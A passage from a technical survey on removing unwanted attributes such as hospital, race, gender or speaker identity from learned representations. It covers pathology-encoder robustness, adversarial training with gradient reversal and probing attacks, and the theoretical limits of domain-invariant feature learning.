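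PathoROB, a benchmark published in June 2026, extended the comparison to 20 encoders and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute whose scientists helped develop it, reports that the hospital could be identified from the encoders' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. Corrections made after training reduced errors caused by hospital differences but did not eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) notes that even combining stain normalisation with batch correction, a statistical adjustment of the vectors, only reduced such errors.

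### Pairing the same tissue across scanners

A designer can collect real images that differ in the ways the network should ignore, instead of imitating each difference with an augmentation. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) does this with a public dataset of tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and digitised on seven scanners. Each training pair shows corresponding regions of tissue under different conditions. All the wrong candidates come from the same scanner and stain as the correct one, so the network cannot find the match by recognising the scanner or stain.

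The researchers fine-tuned seven pathology encoders, adjusting under 5% as many parameters as each encoder contains. They measured robustness with PathoROB's version of the index,

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO counts neighbours of the same class from other centres and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre. An index of 1 means that class always wins. In a second test, the encoder had to find the matching region among 256 candidates under a different scanner or stain.

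| Encoder | Robustness index | Match across scanners | Match across stains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 85.8% → 99.5% | 69.6% → 89.7% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 93.9% → 99.7% | 76.1% → 91.3% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 85.4% → 99.1% | 69.6% → 90.3% |

In the matching tests, the scanner, the stain or both were new to the network, but the tissue was not. Average performance also improved on predicting gene expression and on classifying whole slides. The gain in the robustness index may be slightly overstated because the researchers used that index to decide which stage of training to keep.

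These are large changes in how the vectors are arranged, but a centre can remain readable when the index is high, as it was with Virchow2. The training also cannot address patient mix, because both views show the same patients' tissue. Any difference between the patients of two hospitals therefore counts as content, which the loss encourages the encoder to keep.

Two other papers report similar results. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a different procedure raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 with no observed loss of performance. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) used strong augmentation to train a small add-on to an encoder and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

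Some tasks may not need such measures. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found that several pathology encoders were fairly robust to controlled changes of stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

### Recorded race in chest X-rays

For some attributes, such as race, nobody knows which image features reveal them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays from hospital collections they had not trained on.

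The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, had little effect. The information did not come from one region either, since a ninth of the image was usually almost as good as the whole.

Networks could still predict race from degraded images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. It was 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. Networks could also predict race from images filtered to keep only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing racial information from medical images may be impossible. *Drop the shortcuts*, however,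 reports that image augmentation makes race harder to detect and improves fairness. This does not rule out some of the information surviving.

As with Howard's hospital networks, training a network to predict race doesn't show what a network trained to diagnose disease has kept. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested diagnostic networks directly in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024). They trained 3,456 models to detect conditions such as an enlarged heart in X-rays from a Boston hospital, froze each encoder, and trained a new head to predict age, race or sex from its output. The encoders of standard models held substantial information about all three.

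The models' error rates also differed between groups. The rate of missed diagnoses differed by as much as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Among models trained with different settings, those that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise healthy X-rays, and 0.59 for sex when the task was to find a collapsed lung.

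Yang and colleagues point out that a model does not necessarily use the information it encodes. The correlation between encoding and unfairness makes use more plausible, but it could also arise if some training settings increase both.

Some models were trained against an adversary, and others were trained with more weight on disadvantaged groups. Both approaches could nearly close the gaps between groups at the original hospital while detecting disease about as well as before. However, fairer models tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual disease rates.

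Fairness at the original hospital often failed to carry over to new ones. The correlation between fairness at the original and new hospitals was negative for five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, and only weakly positive for three. One model trained at Stanford wrongly labeled sick men and women healthy at nearly equal rates. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women.

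Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, which is some reason to remove it. But *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that encoding a patient's group is not in itself unfair, and can help when doctors defined the diagnostic categories in a biased way. It also warns that enforcing invariance is likely to make models worse for every group without guaranteeing equal treatment. On this view, a hospital should compare a model's errors across groups of its own patients, regardless of how much demographic information a probe can recover from the encoder.

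## Removing an attribute by training against an adversary

Augmentation works only for attributes that someone knows how to vary, which rules out recorded race in a chest X-ray or the gender of a tweet's author. But if every example is labeled with the attribute, a designer can instead train the encoder to prevent an adversary from predicting it, without knowing how the attribute shows up in the input. Whether this removes the attribute depends on the fifth premise from the first section, that no method can recover an attribute the adversary can't predict.

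### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the standard way of training such a pair. They wanted a classifier that had learned from labelled images in one domain, such as computer-generated street signs, to work on unlabelled images from another, such as photographs of real signs. Their adversary therefore predicts the domain, but the method is the same for any attribute. With encoder h, head c and adversary a, the objective for an image x with class y and domain d is

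E = L_y(c(h(x)), y) − λ L_d(a(h(x)), d)

Here L_y is the loss for predicting the class, L_d is the loss for predicting the domain, and λ is the weight on L_d relative to L_y. Training adjusts the encoder and head to reduce E, and the adversary to increase it by predicting the domain well. Each training step goes as follows.

1. Run a batch of images through the encoder, and run the resulting vectors through both the head and the adversary.
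2. Adjust the head's weights to lower L_y and the adversary's weights to lower L_d.
3. Adjust the encoder's weights θ to lower L_y and raise L_d, with learning rate μ:

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ)

Standard training software lowers every loss it receives, so the minus sign inside the brackets needs special handling. Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, when the software computes how each weight affects the loss.

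For example, suppose the encoder outputs a single number, f = 1, for an image from domain 1, and the adversary gives domain 1 a probability of σ(2f) = 0.88, where σ is the logistic function. The derivative of the adversary's loss with respect to f is −2 × (1 − 0.88) = −0.24. Ordinary gradient descent would raise f and make the domain easier to predict. Reversing the gradient with λ = 1 gives the encoder +0.24 instead, which lowers f towards zero, where the adversary gives domain 1 a probability of 0.5. If f overshoots and becomes negative, the adversary will be confidently wrong, but f will reveal the domain as clearly as before.

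An adversary that has barely started to learn gives noisy gradients, so Ganin and Lempitsky raise λ gradually from 0 towards 1. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

### What an optimal adversary would guarantee

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, worked out the ideal case. Suppose that the adversary is always the best possible predictor of the attribute S from the representation Z. It then outputs the true probability of each value of S given Z, and its average log loss equals H(S | Z), the uncertainty that remains about the attribute. An encoder that maximises this loss can raise it no higher than H(S). If it gets that far,

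I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z) = 0

and the representation is independent of the attribute. No attacker of any kind could then do better than a constant guess.

The encoder must also support its main task, predicting the label. If the attribute is unrelated to the label, as with the lighting of a photograph and the identity of the person in it, Xie and colleagues show that removing the attribute and predicting the label can both be achieved optimally at the same time. If the two are correlated, the goals conflict, and the weight on the adversary determines how much information about the attribute remains. Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019) also describe this trade-off in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*.

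A real adversary is a network of limited size with limited training. As Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, point out, its expected loss L_d can only be equal to or higher than H(S | Z), which means that

H(S) − L_d ≤ I(S; Z)

The encoder pushes the left side of the inequality down to zero, but the right side can stay above zero. For a balanced attribute with two values, H(S) is one bit, and an adversary that always assigns each value a probability of 50% has a loss of one bit. The inequality then guarantees only that the representation contains at least zero bits about the attribute.

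The adversary may be too weak. No linear adversary can predict the colour from the layer in the first section that holds b and b·k, although the two numbers together determine it. An adversary that is strong enough may still lag behind the encoder. Ganin and Lempitsky noted that the adversary's loss measures the difference between domains only if the adversary is optimal, and that the distributions it has to separate keep changing while the encoder learns.

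A toy model shows how much the lag can matter. Suppose the encoder stores an attribute k, which is +1 or −1, as the number w·k. The adversary multiplies this number by a weight a and guesses the sign of the result, so it is always right if a and w have the same sign and always wrong if they differ. Each gradient step moves a in the direction of w, and w in the direction of −a. If λ = 1 and the steps are small, the point (a, w) travels in a circle around the origin. The adversary's accuracy swings between 100% and 0%, yet an attacker trained on the frozen encoder could read the attribute perfectly at any moment except the instants when w crosses zero. Other forces in larger networks may damp such cycles, but the adversary's score during training is not a safe measure of removal.

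### Elazar and Goldberg's attackers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested what a newly trained attacker could find after adversarial training on tweets. The two main tasks were to predict whether a tweet's emojis had been positive or negative, as a stand-in for sentiment, and whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and user names before training.

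The attributes to remove were the tweet author's race, gender and age group. The race labels came from a collection in which they were inferred from an author's location and choice of words, so they largely track dialect. The gender and age labels came from the profiles of 436 Twitter users. Each experiment had about 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets. The task labels and attributes were balanced, so guessing was right 50% of the time and an attacker could not infer race from sentiment.

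The encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word. The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture, with one hidden layer of 300 units, and trained on the same tweets. They differed only in that the adversary trained alongside the encoder, while the attacker trained from scratch after the encoder was frozen.

| Main task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Main task, without → with adversary |
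|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

The adversaries finished near 50% in every case. For race under the sentiment task, the adversary scored 49.0% and the attacker 56.0%. With 10,000 tweets, the standard error of each score is about half a point, so sampling noise can't explain the gap. When Elazar and Goldberg gave the attacker 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, its score rose to 59.7%.

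Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing for race under the sentiment task. It removed only about a sixth for gender, although the adversary's score looked just as reassuring.

The attributes could still be predicted even from the encoder's representations of the tweets it was trained on. Attackers that learned from 90% of those tweets scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on the other 10%. If the encoder and adversary had merely overfit, removing the attributes only from their training tweets, the attackers should have done no better than guessing.

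Rare words account for some of the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random starting points and picked out the tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly. The words in these tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than the words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Training adjusts a rare word's vector only when the word appears, which may be too rarely to erase its link with one group. The recurrent layer contributed more to the leakage than the word vectors did. The attacker scored 67.8% on an encoder that combined well-guarded word vectors with a leaky recurrent layer, and 59.3% on the opposite combination.

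Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. The table gives the attacker's accuracy. The main task is sentiment for race and mentions for gender and age.

| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (300 units, weight 1) | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 500 units | 56.7% | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| Weight 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
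| Weight 5 | main task failed | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries at once | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

None of the larger adversaries helped remove race, and the adversary size that worked best for gender was among the worst for age. Using five adversaries with different starting weights improved removal most consistently, perhaps because each acted on a different part of the representation. With ten adversaries, the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

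They also built a harder version in which sentiment and race were correlated during training. Without an adversary, the attacker scored 73.5% on balanced test data. The standard adversary reduced this to 60.6% and five adversaries to 58.6%, but every larger adversary left more leakage than the standard one, up to 69.4%. These results fit better with a problem in the training process, such as lag, than with the adversary's size being the main limitation, since adding units should then have helped.

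*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up co-written by Elazar, tested whether the age and gender results would hold for other people. On tweets by people missing from the training data, attackers on adversarially trained encoders still scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On most other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, they scored close to chance, but so did most attackers on encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new people.

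This weakens the case that leakage of age and gender matters in practice. It doesn't explain the gap between adversary and attacker, since both worked with the same sample and only the attacker found the patterns. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which dialect could be a more general clue.

### Uncertain adversaries and penalties without adversaries

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the adversarial objective in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*. Their Adversarial Scrubber is a small network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model. The encoder and scrubber are trained to make the adversary uncertain by maximising the entropy of its predictions, whereas gradient reversal trains them to make it wrong. An encoder can make the adversary wrong about a two-valued attribute by swapping the codes for the two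 values, as in the toy model. The researchers saw this happen when they added a second loss that penalised correct predictions, so they dropped that loss for two-valued attributes.

They also prove that the scrubber's output doesn't leak the attribute if training converges, the adversary's loss is convex in its weights, and the adversary predicts the attribute as accurately as possible from that output. The last two conditions are hard to meet together. A linear adversary has a convex loss but can miss nonlinear information, while a network with hidden layers can find more but generally has a non-convex loss. The theorem's assumptions therefore rule out most of what went wrong in the LSTM experiments.

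The scrubber did well at removing age and gender. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for a newly trained nonlinear probe. Random guessing would score 50 here.

| Attribute | BERT trained without adversary | Encoder, before scrubber | After scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 81.7 | 69.7 | 58.2 |
| Gender | 68.6 | 62.3 | 48.6 |
| Age | 59.0 | 62.4 | 50.5 |

Race could still be predicted, and by the accuracy measure it leaked more than from the LSTM with five adversaries (8.2 points above chance, compared with 4.8), but BERT had started with far more information about race. The middle column shows that, as with the projection head, the layer that feeds the adversary loses more information than the layer before it. Keeping the encoder and discarding the scrubber would bring back most of the leakage.

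Probes with similar accuracy can differ in how many examples they needed to reach it, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also measured description length. They split the labels into blocks of increasing size, train the probe on all earlier blocks before each new one, and add up the bits needed to encode the new labels given the probe's predictions. A probe that needs many examples to succeed gets a higher total than one that needs few. For race, the scrubber raised the total from 176.2 to 290.6, so the remaining information had also become harder for a probe to learn to extract.

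Moyer and colleagues do without an adversary and penalise an upper bound on the information:

I(S; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) − H(X | S) − E[log p(X | Z, S)]

Here p is a decoder that reconstructs the input X from the representation Z and the attribute S. H(X | S) depends only on the data. To lower the rest of the bound, the encoder has to store as little as possible about X while still letting the decoder reconstruct it. Since the decoder receives S separately, storing S in Z as well uses bits without improving the reconstruction. A poor decoder makes the bound too high, whereas a poor adversary makes the estimate of the information too low.

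They compared this penalty with the adversarial method of Xie and colleagues on census records, with gender as the attribute to remove. A newly trained attacker predicted gender correctly 88.8% of the time from the adversarially trained representation and 77.6% of the time from the one trained with the penalty. Accuracy on the main task was similar. Always guessing the more common gender is right 67.5% of the time, so the attacker still did about ten points better than guessing when the penalty was used.

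Xie and colleagues reported attribute predictions close to the baseline, but they tested with logistic regression. Moyer and colleagues used attackers with up to three hidden layers, and found that a newly trained adversary could easily predict the attribute even when the adversary from training did badly. They note that they may not have reproduced the original method exactly.

The kind of attacker can matter as much as its size. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), networks learned to suppress a feature without an adversary. Linear probes could then barely detect the feature, but a probe made of decision trees still reached an AUC of 0.72, down from 0.93. Adding a little noise to the representation reduced the tree probe to chance, which suggests the feature had survived at a much smaller scale.

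### Speakers the adversary has never heard

In the tweet experiments, the attacker had to predict the same categories as the adversary. Hiding a speaker's identity in speech recognition is harder, because the system has to protect people who were not in the training data. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) studied a system in which an encoder on the user's device sends a representation of the speech to a server, which transcribes it. Their adversary learned to distinguish 251 speakers in audiobook recordings.

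They tested the result in two ways. In the closed-set test, the adversary's network trained for a little longer on the frozen encoder and then had to identify the same 251 speakers from new recordings. In the open-set test, a separate speaker-recognition system had to decide whether two recordings came from the same person, using 29 speakers it had not trained on. They scored this test by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the right person. A higher rate means better privacy, and guessing gives 50%.

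| Representation | Closed-set accuracy | Open-set equal error rate | Wrongly transcribed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound features before the encoder | 93.1% | 5.72% | – |
| Encoder, no adversary | 46.3% | 23.07% | 10.9% |
| Encoder, adversary weight 0.5 | 6.4% | 21.97% | 12.5% |
| Encoder, adversary weight 2 | 2.5% | 19.56% | 12.5% |

The adversary almost solved the problem as measured by the closed-set test, although 2.5% accuracy is still about six times the chance level for 251 speakers. But in the open-set test, new speakers became easier to recognise as the adversary's weight increased. Ordinary training for speech recognition had done more to hide their identities than adding the adversary did.

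Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have failed because it was too small, was trained on too few speakers, or was never trained to compare two recordings. An encoder can defeat a classifier of 251 particular voices by scrambling the features that separate those voices, without necessarily affecting the features that distinguish people in general. The open-set system was a different kind of attacker and also a stronger one, because it was trained on far more speech than the adversary.

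### Larger models and recent tests

These encoders are small by current standards, but the gap persists. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the attributes as training progressed, yet a newly trained logistic regression still recovered considerable information about them.

For a large language model, the results depend on which vector one tests. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient reversal to the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B while training it to summarise hospital notes. The attribute to be removed was the patient's recorded race, which had five equally common categories, so guessing is right 20% of the time. They attached the adversary only to the final layer's activation vector at the last word-piece of the prompt,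 and adjusted only a small set of weights added to the model.

Newly trained attackers on that vector scored 20.3% with a linear probe and 20.6% with a nonlinear one, so the gap closed as far as these probes could detect. But this was an easy case, because ordinary fine-tuning without the adversary gave 23.0% and 21.9%, which left little to remove. The confidence intervals for the linear probes also overlap slightly. The success was temporary, too. Liu and colleagues had selected this version of the model, from step 1,200, by testing saved versions with a probe on separate data. When the same training continued to step 2,000, both probes' scores rose to almost 23%.

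A linear probe on the average of the activations over the whole prompt, however, scored about 32% both before and after the adversarial training. Liu and colleagues then trained the model against a nonlinear adversary that read this average directly, but a linear probe still scored 30.8% on the version with the least leakage. The model can draw on every position in the prompt when it writes, and a classifier that read its summaries could still predict recorded race 29.9% of the time. The figure was about the same for summaries written by people (29.8%), so some of the clues are probably part of the medical content.

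In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared several removal methods on tables of personal data and chest X-rays, and reported that most well-known ones fail to remove demographic information accurately. For their main tests on tabular data, they used fair normalising flows, a method that did work and that matches the groups' distributions directly. In one test on Dutch census data, it lowered the score of fresh probes for the protected attribute from 0.77 to 0.52, but also lowered the AUC for the main task from 0.90 to 0.71.

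Some of that loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group than another. A classifier that uses a representation independent of the group must predict the disease equally often in both groups, so it makes errors in at least one. Parikh and colleagues suspect that adversarial training improved models in earlier studies because it did not remove the attribute completely.

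## Making features the same across domains

Ganin and Lempitsky designed gradient reversal to help a classifier trained in one domain work in another. They hid the domain from an adversary only to achieve this, so researchers can judge the method by its accuracy in the new domain as well as by how much information it removes.

Researchers study two versions of the problem. In domain adaptation, a network trains on labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled examples from the target domain where it will be used. In domain generalisation, it trains on labelled examples from several domains and must then work in a domain that was not in its training data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) consider domain generalisation closer to real prediction problems, in which nobody can foresee how new data will differ.

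### Matching features or matching predictions

Most methods train the encoder with the goal that its representation, called its features, should have the same distribution in every domain. This means the mutual information between the domain D and the features Z should be zero, I(D; Z) = 0, so the network has to drop everything that reveals the domain. Some methods use an adversary to do this. CORAL matches only the mean and covariance of the features across domains. Other methods reduce the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of a chosen set of functions of the features.

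Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead requires the best classifier on top of the features to be the same in every domain. Ideally, I(Y; D | Z) = 0, which means that someone who knows the features can't predict the label Y any better by also knowing the domain. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, give the usual training loss for a network h:

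L = Σᵢ [ Rᵢ(h) + α (d/dt Rᵢ(t·h) at t = 1)² ]

Rᵢ is the average loss in domain i, and t multiplies the network's outputs. If the derivative is not zero, a more confident or less confident classifier would have a lower loss in domain i, so the shared classifier is not optimal there. Suppose a green background means a 90% chance of a cow in one domain and 70% in another. The best log-odds are then 2.2 and 0.85. No single weight on the background suits both domains, so the penalty pushes the network to stop using it.

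The two approaches can differ in what they require the network to drop. Suppose photographs of cows and camels come from two countries, where the cameras tint images differently. Feature matching requires the network to drop the tint because it reveals the country. IRM allows the network to keep it because the tint doesn't change what the animal's shape implies about the label.

Now suppose the background is green for 90% of cows and 10% of camels in the first country, and for 10% of cows and 90% of camels in the second. If both animals are equally common, half the photographs in each country have a green background. A network that recorded only the background would therefore have the same distribution of features in both countries. But a green background usually means a cow in the first country and a camel in the second, so IRM requires the network to discard the background.

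IRM can only detect a relation that changes between the training domains. If cows stand on green fields equally often in every domain, IRM can keep the background as a feature. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a penalty on H(Z | Y), the uncertainty about the features Z given the label Y. They prove that this can filter out the background if the features are a linear mix of reliable and unreliable parts, the two parts are independent given the label, and the reliable part varies less within each class. The last assumption could easily fail when cows appear in many poses on uniformly green fields.

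### Matched features with opposite labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which feature matching succeeds completely and the classifier still fails. Each input is a single number x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 if x is above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 if x is below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 for inputs between −1/2 and 3/2 is always right in both domains.

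Let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. In both domains, the resulting feature z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no adversary could tell the domains apart. But source examples now have label 1 when z is above 1/2, and target examples have label 1 when z is below 1/2. For example, the source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both become 0.8, although the first has label 1 and the second has label 0. Whatever a classifier outputs for a given z, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

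ε_S + ε_T = 1

where ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and the target. A classifier that is perfect in the source is always wrong in the target.

Another encoder could map each target input x to 2 − x. This would also match the features perfectly, and the source and target labels would agree. Both encoders allow zero source error, so training without target labels gives no reason to prefer the second.

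This is consistent with the classical theory behind feature matching, which bounds the target error by the source error, a measure of the difference between the domains, and λ*, the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve on the two domains. λ* is 0 for the original inputs, but the encoder raises it to 1, and designers cannot observe this without target labels. Zhao and colleagues derive a bound that replaces λ* with the disagreement between the two domains' labelling rules, but measuring that disagreement also requires target labels.

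### When one domain has more positives

Matching also has a cost when the shares of the labels differ, as with a disease that is more common in one group. Suppose that 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them predicts "positive" for the same share p of examples in each. Its error rate is the sum of its false positives and false negatives, which is at least the difference between them, and that difference is the gap between p and the true share of positives. Therefore

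ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p − 0.5| + |p − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

A classifier that makes no errors in the source must misclassify at least 40% of target examples. If the two feature distributions don't match exactly, the predicted shares can differ by at most δ, the total variation distance between the distributions, so the total error is at least 0.4 − δ.

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result with the Jensen-Shannon distance d, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

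ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))²

This holds whenever the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do. For label shares of 50% and 90%, the squared distance between the labels is about 0.147, so the bound is only 0.07 when the features match perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that their bound is not always tight, and they give a counterexample with equal label shares in both domains, where the bound is 0 although the true total is 1.

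They also trained adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digits with different proportions of each label. Accuracy in the target domain peaked in fewer than ten iterations, then declined while accuracy in the source domain kept improving. This is consistent with what one would expect from the bound, but the experiment does not rule out other causes, such as a growing mismatch between the labelling rules.

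Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, express the cost in bits. They assume that the label and domain each have two values and that the input determines both. If the features contain no information about the domain, the most they can contain about the label is

H(Y) − Δ · H(D)

where Δ is the difference between the domains' shares of positives. With two equally large domains and shares of 50% and 90%, H(Y) is 0.88 bits, Δ is 0.4 and H(D) is 1 bit, so at most 0.48 bits about the label can survive.

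A simple encoder shows why the other 0.4 bits are lost. Let Z be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, and let every example below 0.5 be positive and every example above 0.9 be negative. Examples between 0.5 and 0.9 are negative in the source and positive in the target. For this 40% of examples, the label depends entirely on the domain, and Z contains no information about the domain.

The loss is smaller when one domain supplies most of the data. If only 1% of the examples come from the target, H(D) is 0.08 bits and the loss is about 0.03 bits, because the encoder can concentrate its errors on the target domain, where predictions may still be poor.

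A designer who wants to keep all the information about the label must instead accept at least I(D; Y) bits about the domain, which is 0.15 bits in this example. The theory can also identify an encoder that could be improved. If features contain 0.1 bits about the domain and lack 0.2 bits about the label, then

0.1/0.147 + 0.2/0.4 ≈ 1.18

If the total is above 1, another encoder could keep more information about the label without keeping more about the domain. Zhao and colleagues extend the lower bound on error to domain generalisation, using the training domains in place of the source and target domains.

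### Why matching leaves the choice of features open

An encoder can choose the wrong features even when the source and target have the same share of each label. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with two coordinates between −1 and 1. The label is 1 whenever the second coordinate is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target.

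Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly, so an encoder that has to keep only one could keep either. If it keeps the second, it makes no errors in the target, but if it keeps the first, it gets every target label wrong, because a negative first coordinate implies label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. No other method could solve this problem without further assumptions, since neither the source labels nor the unlabelled target data gives a reason to prefer one coordinate.

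When features are not invertible, several inputs share one feature vector. The probability that this vector has label 1 can differ between domains even if each input would have the same label in both, because it is an average over those inputs, weighted by how common each is in the domain. An invertible encoder avoids this problem but keeps all the information about the domain. As a compromise, Johansson and colleagues suggest also training the encoder to reconstruct its input, which should keep it close to invertible.

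They also argue that matching is stricter than adaptation requires. If the source contains examples of everything in the target, a classifier can learn from the source alone, even if the proportions differ. They tested this with handwritten digits, keeping all ten in the source and removing more and more from the target. Adversarially trained networks did steadily worse as the proportions diverged. When the target digits also had photographs as backgrounds, adversarial training helped at first, but once enough digits were removed, it was no better than training on the source alone.

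The researchers then froze the encoders and trained new classifiers on the target labels. The new classifiers were almost as accurate as networks trained entirely on the target. The features still contained nearly all the information about which digit an image showed, but the classifier trained on the source could not use it correctly.

A more flexible encoder has more ways to match domains. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) considers an encoder that can compute any function, and two domains that share no inputs. The encoder can give the feature 1 to every positive source example and 0 to every negative one. In the target domain, it can give 1 to any set of examples that makes up the same share of the domain as the positives do in the source, and 0 to the rest. The features then match and the source error is zero, but the target examples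 given 1 could all be negative.

Shu and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by attaching the adversary to different layers of a network adapting from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. They used logistic regression to estimate a lower bound on the remaining difference between the domains, where 0 means no difference was found. The table omits two layers at which training was unstable.

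| Layers between adversary and output | Remaining difference | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.644 | 99.0% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 0.486 | 99.2% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 0.235 | 99.3% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 97.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 0.036 | 94.8% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 98.6% | 35.0% |

The network whose source and target features matched most closely had a target accuracy of only 35.0%. Logistic regression could easily tell the domains apart using the features of the most accurate network. Placing the adversary near the output leaves more layers before it that can rearrange the target images to fit the source.

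### When matching works

The theoretical failures involve encoders of unlimited flexibility or specially constructed data. Shu and colleagues point out that adversarial training often succeeds anyway, and suggest that convolutional networks and gradient descent restrict the encoder enough to favour sensible matches. The table shows target accuracy for five of their transfers. The last column shows accuracy when training also penalises uncertain predictions for target images and predictions that change when an image changes slightly.

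| Source → target | Source only | With adversary | With added penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → digits on photographs | 59.9% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 86.2% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 40.9% | 60.6% | 73.3% |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 82.4% | 68.3% | 94.5% |
| Objects in STL-10 → objects in CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 71.4% |

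The adversary helped most when the same digits or signs appeared in a different visual style, but it made results worse in the fourth row. The penalties encourage the network to place its class boundaries in gaps between clusters of target images. This rules out matches that cut through a cluster, but not matches that swap the labels of two whole clusters. In the last row, the researchers had set the adversary's weight to zero, so feature matching did not contribute to the improvement to 71.4%. They also tuned their methods on 1,000 labelled target images, which a designer without target labels could not do.

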